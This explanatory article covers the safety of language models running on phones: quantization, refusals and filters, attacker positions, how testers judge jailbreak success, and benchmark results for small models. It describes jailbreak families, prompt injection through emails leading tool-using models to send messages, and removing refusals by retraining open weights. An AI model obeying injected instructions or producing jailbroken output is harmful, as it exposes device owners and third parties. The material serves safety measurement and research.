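# Safety of on-device language models under adversarial inputs, and how to measure it on a phone

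## What is an on-device language model, and what counts as an attack on it?

An on-device language model runs on the user's own phone or computer, not on a company's server. Like any language model, it takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), scores every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Phones use these models to summarise recordings, suggest replies to messages and flag likely scams, all without a network connection. Makers train the models to decline requests for harmful content, and some add checks that are separate from the model. Research on the safety of on-device models examines how well these defences withstand deliberate attacks when the model has been compressed to fit the device's hardware and usually only the owner sees the conversations.

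### How a model reaches the phone

Most people with a language model on their phone never chose to install it. On Android, a system service called AICore downloads, runs and updates Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, according to Google's developer guide *Gemini Nano*. Apps send requests to AICore and get text back. They all share one copy of the model, so no app needs its own large download, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. Apple's model similarly comes with the operating system, and apps use it through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework.

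The other way to get a model onto a phone is to download it. Some makers publish their models' weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what a model writes. Anyone may copy the file onto a phone and open it in a suitable app, and a developer can also ship the file inside an app. Models with published weights are called open models.

A runtime is the software that loads the model's weights and does the multiplications for each token. It can use the phone's general-purpose processor (CPU), its graphics processor (GPU) or its neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip built for neural-network arithmetic. Google calls its NPU a TPU, and Apple calls its own the Neural Engine. The same model may run on different processors in different phones. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, told developers that Google's preview models would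 run on the newest accelerators from Google, MediaTek and Qualcomm, and that other phones would use a CPU version "not representative of final production performance". Developers who bring their own models can use Google's LiteRT runtime, which can run on the Pixel 10's TPU. The open-source runtime llama.cpp is a common choice for downloaded model files.

### Memory and rounding

Memory limits how large a phone's model can be. The weights take up

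memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

so a model with 3 billion weights needs 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, the usual full-precision format, and about 1.5 GB at 4 bits. On a phone that difference settles the matter. An iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use only about 6 GB for a model, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, the July 2026 announcement of a company that specialises in extreme compression. The same 6 GB must also hold the intermediate results that the model keeps for every token of the conversation so far (its KV cache). At 16 bits, the 3-billion-weight model would use up the allowance before it had read a word.

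Quantization gets around this by rounding the weights so that each can be stored with fewer bits. For example, the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and −0.04 can be stored as signed 4-bit integers, which range from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, the largest weight just fits. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file stores these four integers and one copy of the scale for the whole group. When the model runs, the runtime multiplies each integer by the scale and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. The first weight is unchanged, the second and third have shifted by 0.02 and 0.01, and the fourth has become zero. Rounding can move a weight by at most half the scale, here 0.05, which is small compared with 0.70 but larger than the fourth weight's original size of 0.04.

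Fewer bits make the steps coarser. If only −1, 0 and 1 were available, the same rule would need a scale of 0.7, and the four weights would round to 0.7, 0, 0 and 0. Plain rounding works very poorly at that level. Apple (2025) instead used quantization-aware training to compress its phone model of about 3 billion weights to 2 bits each. In this method, the model keeps learning with rounding already applied, so that the remaining weights can adjust. Apple then trained small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, to recover lost quality. By Apple's own measurements, the compressed model did about 4.6% worse on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, and 1.5% better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

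Labels such as "4-bit" are approximate because the scales take up space and many files keep some parts of the model at higher precision. PrismML says a good 4-bit build of a 27-billion-weight model takes up 18 GB, while the formula gives 13.5 GB. The Decoder reports another PrismML example, a build with "2-bit" in its name that averages 2.8 bits per weight. A safety result for "the 4-bit version" of a model is hard to interpret unless the tester names the exact file.

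### The models on phones in late 2026

Several generations of Gemini Nano are in use at once because the version depends on the phone. Google built nano-v3 on the architecture of Gemma 3n, an open model (Google, 2025). Its successor, Gemini Nano 4, comes in Fast and Full versions, which derive from the open models Gemma 4 E2B and E4B (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026). Google's list for Nano 4 included seven phones in late August, according to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026). Apple introduced two new on-device models in June 2026, both of which it built with Google. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists the iPhones that get the larger one.

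| Model | Size or origin | Phones | How it arrives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano, nano-v2 | Not given | Pixel 9 series, Galaxy Z Fold7, Xiaomi 15 and others | System service | Google |
| Gemini Nano, nano-v3 | Architecture of Gemma 3n | Pixel 10 series, Galaxy S26 series, OnePlus 15 and others | System service | Google |
| Gemini Nano 4 | Gemma 4 E2B (Fast) and E4B (Full) | Pixel 11 series, Galaxy Z Flip 8, Z Fold 8 and Z Fold 8 Ultra | System service | Android Authority |
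| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion weights | Apple devices, no list given | Operating system | Apple |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion weights, 1 to 4 billion active | iPhone 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air | Operating system | *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Open models | Phones without AICore too, through Google's AI Edge Gallery app | Download | Chou and Chang |
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 27 billion weights in 3.9 GB | iPhone 17 Pro | Download | PrismML |

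The brand name of a phone's AI features does not reliably identify the model behind them. On 10 November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that Google's package of AI features of that name was coming to the Pixel 10, which launched with nano-v3, and to Motorola's Signature 27. Samsung's new foldables had Nano 4 in August but lacked two of the features Google had built for the Pixel 11. Anyone testing a phone's safety therefore needs to record the model's version, which an Android app can get by querying AICore.

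AFM 3 Core Advanced departs furthest from the usual design. Apple keeps its weights in flash storage because holding all 20 billion in working memory would take up a large share of what a phone has. Most of the weights belong to blocks called "experts", and any one request needs only a few of them. Flash is too slow for fetching new experts at every token, so a small part of the model that stays loaded in memory picks a set when it reads the prompt and occasionally revises the choice while generating the answer. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports measurements made on a MacBook Pro without opening any model file. The flash file was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per weight. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety checks together used 2.0 GiB of memory, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. A phone may behave differently. The design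 matters for safety testing because two prompts may use partly different weights, so good behaviour on one topic is weaker evidence about another than it would be for an ordinary model.

PrismML's 1-bit Bonsai 27B is a large model compressed to fit on a phone. Each weight is either −1 or +1, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. The company's figure of 1.125 bits per weight is consistent with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, since 1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125. The model's average score over fifteen benchmarks is 76.1, compared with 85.0 for Qwen3.6 27B, the full-precision model it was made from. Mathematics fell only from 95.3 to 91.7, but instruction following fell from 78.4 to 65.8 and tool use from 80.0 to 66.0. The drop in tool use seems inconsistent with PrismML's remark that tool calling stays within a few points. None of the benchmarks measures whether the model still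 refuses what the original refused. It is also unclear which phones can run the model. Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB* repeats the company's statement that an iPhone 15 is enough, but the standard iPhone 15 has half the memory of the 12 GB phone in PrismML's example.

### Trained refusals and filters

Two kinds of protection can prevent a harmful request from getting a harmful answer. The first is in the model's weights. After a model has learned to continue text, its maker trains it further on examples and ratings that favour declining certain requests. This produces trained refusals, in which the model itself writes that it cannot help. The model file does not separate the weights responsible for refusing from those responsible for grammar or arithmetic, and quantization rounds them all.

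A filter is a separate check on the model's input or output that can block either one. AICore filters both. Apple combines training in many languages with what it calls guardrail models, which are specific to each language. On the Mac that Simon examined, these checks ran in their own process and took 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB. They used two models, a text classifier and an image guard, with 300 million weights each. The system log also contained a reference to a list of forbidden output tokens. Simon points out that Apple can update the safety models without changing the main one.

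The distinction between a model's trained refusals and the filters around it matters most when someone downloads the model. A person who downloads Gemma 4 gets whatever refusals Google trained into it, but not AICore's filters. The distinction also makes test results harder to interpret. If a phone blocks a request, the model may have refused it or a filter may have stopped it, and only a refusal by the model is evidence about its weights.

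### Three positions for an attacker

The simplest hostile input is a direct harmful request, which asks for harmful content without disguise. It is barely an attack, but it provides a baseline, because a model that answers such requests has no defence for cleverer inputs to break. A jailbreak is an input written or optimised to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The attacker might present the request as fiction, or use a search algorithm to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. With both kinds of input, the attacker is the phone's user, and any victims are mostly other people.

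In prompt injection, the attacker is instead a third party who supplies text that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and hides instructions in it that replace those of the user or the developer. The phone's owner is the victim and may notice nothing. Phones give attackers many opportunities because much of the text their models process was written by other people. Google's *About Android AICore* lists reply suggestions in WhatsApp and other messaging apps, summaries of recordings and the detection of scam messages among the common uses. Scammers have an obvious motive to evade scam detection.

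How much damage an injection can do depends on what the model's output controls. A corrupted summary misleads one reader, but an instruction hidden in an email can do more if the model has tools, meaning functions in the app that it can call. It could then make the model look up contacts or send a message. Apple's framework lets developers give the model tools, and Chou and Chang promised tool calling for Android's interface during the preview.

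Whoever supplied the model file holds the third position. They can openly remove the model's refusals, or secretly plant behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Users of a built-in model have to trust Apple or Google, while users of a downloaded model have to trust whoever made and uploaded the file, and sometimes the runtime as well. For example, the model card for PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a less compressed version of the phone model, directs users to the company's modified copies of llama.cpp and of MLX, a runtime for Apple's chips.

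Testers report the results of all these kinds of attack as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a scoring method counts as successful. The ASR can vary a good deal with the scoring method.

It is debatable how much a user's attack on a phone model matters. Apple said in 2025 that it had not designed its phone model as a chatbot for general world knowledge, so a jailbreak may well extract nothing that a web search wouldn't find. A determined person can also download an open model whose refusals have already been removed. But built-in models are also on the phones of children and many others who would never look for such a file, and limited knowledge becomes less of a safeguard as models like Bonsai fit nine times as many weights on the same hardware. Limited knowledge gives no protection against prompt injection, where the harm comes from the model's access to the owner's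 messages and tools.

### What changes when no server is involved

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can log conversations, notice an account that keeps rephrasing the same forbidden request, suspend it, and tighten a filter the same day. Running the model on the phone removes most of these defenses and lets an attacker keep trying in private. AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers once it has processed them, so nobody can search them later for the attempts that worked.

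On Android, AICore limits how often an attacker can try. It sets a quota for each app, returns an error when requests come too fast, can cut an app off for longer if it uses too much battery, and serves only the app in the foreground. These limits slow automated attacks and automated safety tests on Gemini Nano equally, but they do not apply to an open model running in the attacker's own runtime. Since Nano 4 derives from Gemma 4, an attacker could also develop a jailbreak on the open model, on a desktop computer with no quota, and then try it on the phone. Google's further optimisations and AICore's filters might stop the jailbreak from working there, but the only way to find out is to test it.

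Fixes take longer to arrive, and the delay varies. AICore replaces models in the background without waiting for a new version of Android, and keeps the old model for up to three days in case the new one fails. A phone gets no updates while it is switched off or offline, and the older phones in Google's lists stay on older generations of Nano. The maker of a downloadable model can publish a safer version but cannot recall existing copies, so owners get the fix only if they download the new file.

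Open models are also vulnerable because attackers have their weights. An attacker can use the weights to calculate how each change to a prompt changes the probability of a refusal, which makes the search for jailbreaks far more efficient, or can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Built-in models are also stored on the phone, but the operating system protects them, and Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering.

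Running a model on the phone also has other safety benefits. Private messages that never leave the phone cannot leak from a company's server or be read there by its employees. If the model is built in, the operating system can also control the app's access to the weights. On Simon's Mac, apps could reach the model only through a system service, which called both the model and the safety process. AICore isolates each request from the others and has no direct internet access, and its downloads pass through a separate component whose source code Google publishes. An injected instruction that takes over an answer therefore cannot make AICore itself send the owner's data anywhere. The app that receives the answer does not have this restriction. Its developer decides what it does with the text, and Google's terms make the developer solely responsible for the app's safety.

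## How do testers decide whether an attack succeeded?

A safety test needs a set of prompts, a model to answer them and a judge to label the answers. The judge may be a list of phrases, a small classifier or another language model. Success rates depend so heavily on the choice of judge that comparing two published percentages is of little use unless the reader knows how each tester labelled the answers.

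### Turning labels into rates

The three basic measures are simple fractions:

attack success rate (ASR) = attempts that the judge labels successful ÷ all attempts

refusal rate = harmful requests that the model declines ÷ all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model declines ÷ all harmless requests

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, use the first formula with one answer per attempt and greedy decoding. That makes two versions of a model easy to compare, but it hides answers that the model would give only occasionally. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common variant that counts goals instead of attempts. The attacker gets up to K answers for each harmful goal, and the goal counts as achieved if any one of them passes the judge. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability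 p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a success. They then drew 100 answers to each request, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. A language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. Since nothing limits retries on an open model, a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. Some of the rise may come from judging mistakes, though, because extra answers give the judge more chances to make one.

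### The standard prompt sets

Most testers take their harmful requests from a few public collections. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and is still widely used despite its flaws. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of its 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. Their own set, StrongREJECT, contains only questions with checkable answers that a moderately capable model could give, which suits phone-sized models. The other two sets in the table come from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) and *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024).

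| Prompt set | Harmful prompts | Matched harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | About 500 instructions, plus 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce | None |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours: 200 self-contained, 100 with an accompanying text, 100 on copyrighted material, 110 with an image | None |
| JailbreakBench | 100 behaviours in ten categories | 100 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, plus 8,800 rewordings and translations | None |
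| StrongREJECT | 313 questions in six categories | None |

The benchmarks overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so a model that does well on all of them has passed fewer independent tests than the number of benchmarks suggests.

Benchmarks also differ in what they treat as harmful. SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal advice, which most models answer, so a score of 30% does not mean that a model helps with 30% of crimes. Of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, 27 fulfilled between 20% and 50% of its requests. For HarmBench, one of the researchers spent ten minutes trying to find answers to sampled requests with a search engine. This worked for half of the AdvBench sample and for none of the HarmBench requests that come with an accompanying text. Those HarmBench requests are therefore a better test of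 whether a jailbroken model on a phone gives the user anything that a web search does not.

### Kinds of judge

**Phrase matching** takes the least computation. The tester searches each answer for stock expressions such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success. This misses successful attacks when the model apologises and then complies, and it counts harmless answers as successes when they contain none of the listed phrases. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and counted as successful 64.2% of the answers that the experts did not consider jailbroken. Mazeika and colleagues changed the ASR by up to 30% by changing only how many tokens the model was allowed to write. Testers may want to cut answers short to save time on a slow phone, but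 they should use the same limit for every version of the model.

**Trained classifiers** are models that learn the labelling task from examples. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B to do this. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels and trained Mistral 7B on 2,640 of them. Their classifier labels a full set of SORRY-Bench answers in about 11 seconds on one data-centre GPU, compared with about 260 seconds for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface. A tester can also save the classifier and get the same behaviour from it later, whereas a company may change a hosted model without notice.

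**A language model that gives a yes/no label** needs no training. The tester shows a general-purpose model the request and the answer, and asks whether the answer complies. In Chao and colleagues' comparison of six judges, Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts most often, 90.7% of the time. Smaller models can be unusable because they may refuse to judge a harmful request. A more worrying problem is that language-model judges can miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used 596 human-labelled answers to measure each judge's precision (the share of its reported successes that were real) and recall (the share of real successes that it found). A trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged somewhat too many answers. Three language-model judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the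 worst missed 94% of the harmful answers. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer, with no other changes, flipped between 39% and 88% of their verdicts.

**Graded rubrics** measure how useful an answer would be to the attacker. The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

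score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5, while a refusal always gets 0. Souly and colleagues compared this judge with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average on the same 0-to-1 scale, and the rubric by 0.012.

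*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same human-labelled answers. The five that needed an underlying language model all used the same one. JADES, a rubric that splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate at 92.3%. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES's makers also built that data set, which might have favoured it, but it also came first on a second data set, which contained no refusals, only answers whose success was harder to decide. On that second set, JailbreakBench's yes/no judge had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

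Judges disagree partly because they use different definitions of success. Under HarmBench's criteria, a model that tries to write malware fails the test even if the code does not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. StrongREJECT combines the two in one score. HarmBench's definition is better for testing whether refusals survive quantization, because quantization can weaken a model's refusals and its competence together, and the StrongREJECT score might then barely change. StrongREJECT's definition seems right for measuring how much harm the model on a particular phone can do.

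### The same answers, 80% or 46%

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) attacked a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for a phone. They ended each of 426 SORRY-Bench requests with a string designed to make the quantized model begin its answer agreeably, then applied two judges to the same answers. Phrase matching labelled 341 answers (80.05%) as compliance, while Xie and colleagues' trained Mistral classifier labelled 197 (46.24%).

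Without the attack, the two judges' success rates had been only about 2 points apart, at 46.24% and 44.13%. The attack therefore raised the measured success rate by 34 points under phrase matching, but by only 2 under the trained classifier. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that most of the extra "successes" were only superficially compliant, which makes sense because the attack rewarded only an agreeable opening. Testers should also compare judges on answers produced under attack, since comparing these two on ordinary requests would not have revealed the problem.

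Gaps of this size are not unusual. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that phrase matching and a language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one 4-bit version of Mistral 7B. Nguyen and colleagues got the most extreme result when they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by a StrongREJECT-style rubric, so it ranked first among eight attacks by phrase matching and last by the rubric. They read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

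Which judge is stricter can change from one attack to another, so no fixed correction can convert one judge's figures into another's. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, for example, Nguyen and colleagues' trained classifier classified no attempts as successful, while the rubric gave a success rate of 37.3%.

### Broken answers

The translated requests show that a model can answer without refusing and still give an attacker nothing useful. Jailbreaks themselves cause some of these useless answers. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals, so the jailbreaks could change only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

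Quantization is a second cause, and it can be much larger. Agnihotri and colleagues ran 450 SORRY-Bench requests, without any attack, on Qwen3-1.7B. A language-model judge put compliance at 56.67% for the full-precision model and 77.56% for a 4-bit version. Taken alone, the 21-point rise looks like a collapse of the model's refusals. But they also tested the answers for repetition, using

R = (total 3-grams − unique 3-grams) ÷ total 3-grams

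where a 3-gram is a run of three consecutive words or tokens. They called an answer incoherent if R was above 30%. For example, "I am here to help I am here to help" contains eight 3-grams, of which five are different, so R = 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% and the answer fails. By this test 3.11% of the full-precision model's answers were incoherent, and 42% of the 4-bit model's. One of the 4-bit answers responded to a request for insults by looping on the word "insinuating".

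Agnihotri and colleagues do not report how many answers were both compliant and incoherent, but their totals set limits. For the 4-bit model, 77.56% of answers were compliant and 42% were incoherent, so at least 19.56% must have been both. Coherent compliance was therefore between 35.56% and 58%, compared with 53.56% to 56.67% for the full-precision model. It can have risen by at most 4.4 points, and it may have fallen by as much as 21. The 4-bit model may therefore give coherent harmful answers less often than the original did, even though its overall compliance rate was 21 points higher.

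With only two labels, the tester has to put broken answers somewhere. Phrase matching puts them under compliance, which makes a broken model look dangerous. SORRY-Bench's rules put them under refusal, which makes it look safe, although the judge for Qwen3-1.7B evidently did not follow that rule consistently. Three labels avoid the problem:

- **Refusal:** the model coherently declines.
- **Coherent compliance:** the answer makes a recognisable attempt at what the user asked for.
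- **Failure:** the answer is repetitive, garbled or unrelated to the request.

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, used labels like these for a 13-billion-weight model that reads images and text. They compressed it by pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. With half of the weights removed, refusals fell from 39.0% to 22.0%, compliance fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, and failures rose from zero to 22.0%. Counting the failures as refusals would have given a refusal rate of 44%, making the pruned model look slightly safer than the original. Counting them as compliance would have given a compliance rate of 78%. A 4-bit version of the same model failed only 1.9% of the time, so the choice would hardly have mattered there. The third label is worth the extra work mainly for small or heavily compressed models, which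 include most of those that fit on a phone.

The boundary of the third label is uncertain. A repetition count misses fluent nonsense, and it would throw out an answer that gave real instructions before starting to loop. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares two language-model judges that could label an answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Neither judge called any English answer invalid, but of about 310 Swahili answers, GPT-4o labeled 94 invalid and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 71. At present, the best a tester can do is probably to combine the repetition test, a judge that can choose "failure", and some reading by a person.

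### Checking the judge

A raw agreement rate flatters a judge when most answers have the same label. Suppose two judges each call 90% of answers refusals. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two judges agreed on 90% of answers and chance alone would produce 82%, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the Llama Guard classifier agreed with human labels on 79.2% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, but kappa was only 0.124 because chance alone would have produced about 76%. On Xie and colleagues' human labels, phrase matching had a kappa of 0.37, GPT-4o 0.79 and their trained Mistral classifier 0.81. The HarmBench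 classifier had a kappa of only 0.53, perhaps partly because its makers defined success differently.

Kadadekar used kappa to check the main judge in a large comparison of quantized models, Gemma 3 12B running on a laptop. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of the answers for about $25. Their labels matched on 89.9% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.873, and none of the ten quantized models that had raised the most concern changed category. The main findings are therefore unlikely to depend on using Gemma as the judge.

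However, the kappa of 0.873 seems somewhat too high for refusals. With 89.9% agreement, it implies that chance agreement was only about 20%, but two judges who label responses as refusals at similar rates would agree by chance at least half the time. Chance agreement is presumably this low because Kadadekar pooled four tasks with different labels, such as truthful/untruthful and biased/unbiased, and a judge can never confuse labels from different tasks. On the AdvBench refusals alone, the judges agreed 91.1% of the time, so kappa for that task can be at most about 0.82 if they used the two labels at similar rates. Agreement was lower on jailbreaks (86.1%) and truthfulness (73.8%).

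Two language models could have a perfect kappa and both be wrong, because they learned from similar text and may make the same mistakes. Kadadekar says that harmful answers wrapped in disclaimers are a likely shared blind spot and that the second judge does not replace human labels. Sonnet was stricter than Gemma on these answers, which resemble the ones Gao's judges got wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds that judges become less reliable on answers to jailbreaks and on answers from unfamiliar models. Both problems apply when testers attack a newly quantized phone model.

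The remedy is for people to label a sample of the answers from the test itself. This gives the judge's precision and recall, and a corrected estimate:

true success rate ≈ measured ASR × precision ÷ recall

With the precision (0.835) and recall (0.974) of Gao's trained classifier, a measured ASR of 40% would become 0.40 × 0.835 ÷ 0.974 = 34%. Testers should not reuse these values for another test, because precision depends on how many of the answers are really harmful. If a model almost always refuses, even a careful judge's few false alarms can outnumber the true successes. The sample should include attacked and unattacked answers from both the full-precision and the quantized model, because a judge that errs more on one version will create a false difference between them.

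### Over-refusal as a control

A model that declines every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. To distinguish it from a model that declines only harmful requests, testers also need harmless prompts on similar subjects. JailbreakBench includes a harmless counterpart for each of its harmful behaviours. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. A model that reacts only to the topic will decline both. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless prompts are borderline, and that companies may disagree about whether to answer them. This matters less when testers compare two versions of one model, because both get the same borderline prompts.

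The control of matched harmless requests matters for quantization because a change in the refusal rate can have several causes. If a compressed model declines 10 more harmful requests in every 100, but also 10 more of the matched harmless ones, it is refusing more in general rather than recognising harm better. The definition of "over-refusal" needs checking in published results because it may not count refusals of harmless requests. Kadadekar, for instance, applies the label to a quantized model when its refusals of harmful requests rise by at least 5 points and the quality of its other answers falls by at least 5.

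Testers also need to apply the same three labels to responses to harmless prompts. If a 4-bit model stops refusing harmful prompts but also produces loops and gibberish for 40% of the harmless ones, the lost refusals are probably part of a general breakdown. If it still answers the harmless prompts as well as the original model did, the compression has damaged its refusals in particular.

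## How well do phone-sized models resist jailbreaks?

Small models from the largest developers decline most harmful requests that a user states plainly. When an attacker disguises the requests well, many of these models answer more than half of them. Some less carefully trained small models answer harmful requests even without a disguise. Safety varies so much among models of the same size that a phone's memory limit alone does not determine how safe its model is.

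### Families of jailbreak

Most published jailbreaks belong to one of five families.

| Family | What the attacker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and nesting | Sets the request inside a persona, a story or a story within a story | DeepInception, AutoDAN |
| Rewriting | Has a second language model reword the request, often repeatedly, until the target complies | PAIR, PAP |
| Encodings and other languages | Hides the request in a cipher, in pictures made of characters or in a language that safety training barely covered | ArtPrompt, translation |
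| Optimised suffixes | Searches for a string of characters that makes an agreeable answer more likely | GCG, AutoPrompt |
| Multi-turn escalation | Starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the goal in small steps | Crescendo |

The strongest suffix searches require access to the model's weights. The other types of attack mostly depend on the model's ability to understand a disguised request by keeping track of a story, decoding a cipher or remembering the conversation, which small models often can't do.

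Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared attack types on eight open models, most of them too large for a phone. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and encodings only 12% to 15%. They suggest that encodings may score low because some models fail to decode the request, not because they refuse it. Such rankings can also depend on how the attacks are run. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the order of DeepInception and a rewriting attack by changing only the number and arrangement of attempts.

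### Fifty-nine small models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of phone-sized models in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, which first appeared in March 2025 and has since been revised. They tested 59 open models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion weights. They attacked each model with 12 methods, one of which was to ask the harmful question directly. They used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories. The models used greedy decoding and wrote up to 512 tokens, and the HarmBench classifier judged the answers. The researchers also ran the same tests on two larger models for comparison.

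Of the 59 models, 36 (61.0%) had an average ASR above 40%, and 22 (37.3%) complied with more than half of the plain requests. The table gives the ASR for a selection of models, including both larger models.

| Model | Plain request | PAIR | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 14.3% | 37.1% | 32.9% | 54.3% | 27.5% |
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 52.9% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 1.4% | 31.6% |
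| Gemma 3 1B | 22.9% | 45.7% | 92.9% | 44.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 72.9% | 88.6% | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% | 72.9% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 14B (larger) | 20.0% | 72.9% | 95.7% | 45.7% | 40.6% |
| StableLM 2 12B (larger) | 18.6% | 75.7% | 94.3% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B v1.0 | 71.4% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 41.4% | 58.8% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 75.7% | 84.3% | 80.0% | 45.7% | 68.0% |

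SimpleAdaptive combines an elaborate template with an optimised suffix.

The two headline percentages describe a catalogue of models rather than the models people are likely to have on their phones. The sample includes seven versions of TinyLlama, six of which are among the 22 models that failed on plain requests. None of the 11 models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi families averaged above 40%. The 40% line also separates small models from large ones poorly, because both larger models are above it and four of the small ones exceed it by less than a percentage point.

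The average is also a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve. Five of the 12 methods are suffix searches, so that one family makes up over 40% of the average, whereas a real attacker would use whichever method works best. PAIR alone succeeded more than 60% of the time against most of the models. By that standard, Llama 3.2 3B, with an average of 39.3%, is not robust.

Many of the successful jailbreaks would be of little use to anyone, because the HarmBench classifier also counts poor attempts to help as successes. In most of the weaker families, more than 40% of the text in the successful answers was repetition. The figure was 80% in the Dolly family and under 5% for the two larger models. When asked how to hurt people, one TinyLlama model just repeated a generic phrase about sharp objects.

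Jailbreak success also depended on the topic. Jailbreaks worked at least half the time on average for questions about fraud, illegal activity and political lobbying, but less than 35% of the time for those about hate speech, legal opinions and health. Each category had only five questions and the confidence intervals average 26.5 points wide, so only the broad grouping is very informative.

### Different weaknesses, and apparent strengths

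In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 small models and three with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used five sets of plain harmful requests and five jailbreaks, and judged the responses with Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier. Models that did well on one set of plain requests generally did well on the other four, but a model could resist one jailbreak and be vulnerable to another. Against MiniCPM3 4B, GCG's optimised suffixes worked only 2% of the time, while DeepInception's nested stories worked 62% of the time. Qwen2.5 3B complied with under 1% of plain requests, and ArtPrompt's character pictures succeeded against it only 5.8% of the time, but GCG succeeded 80% of the time.

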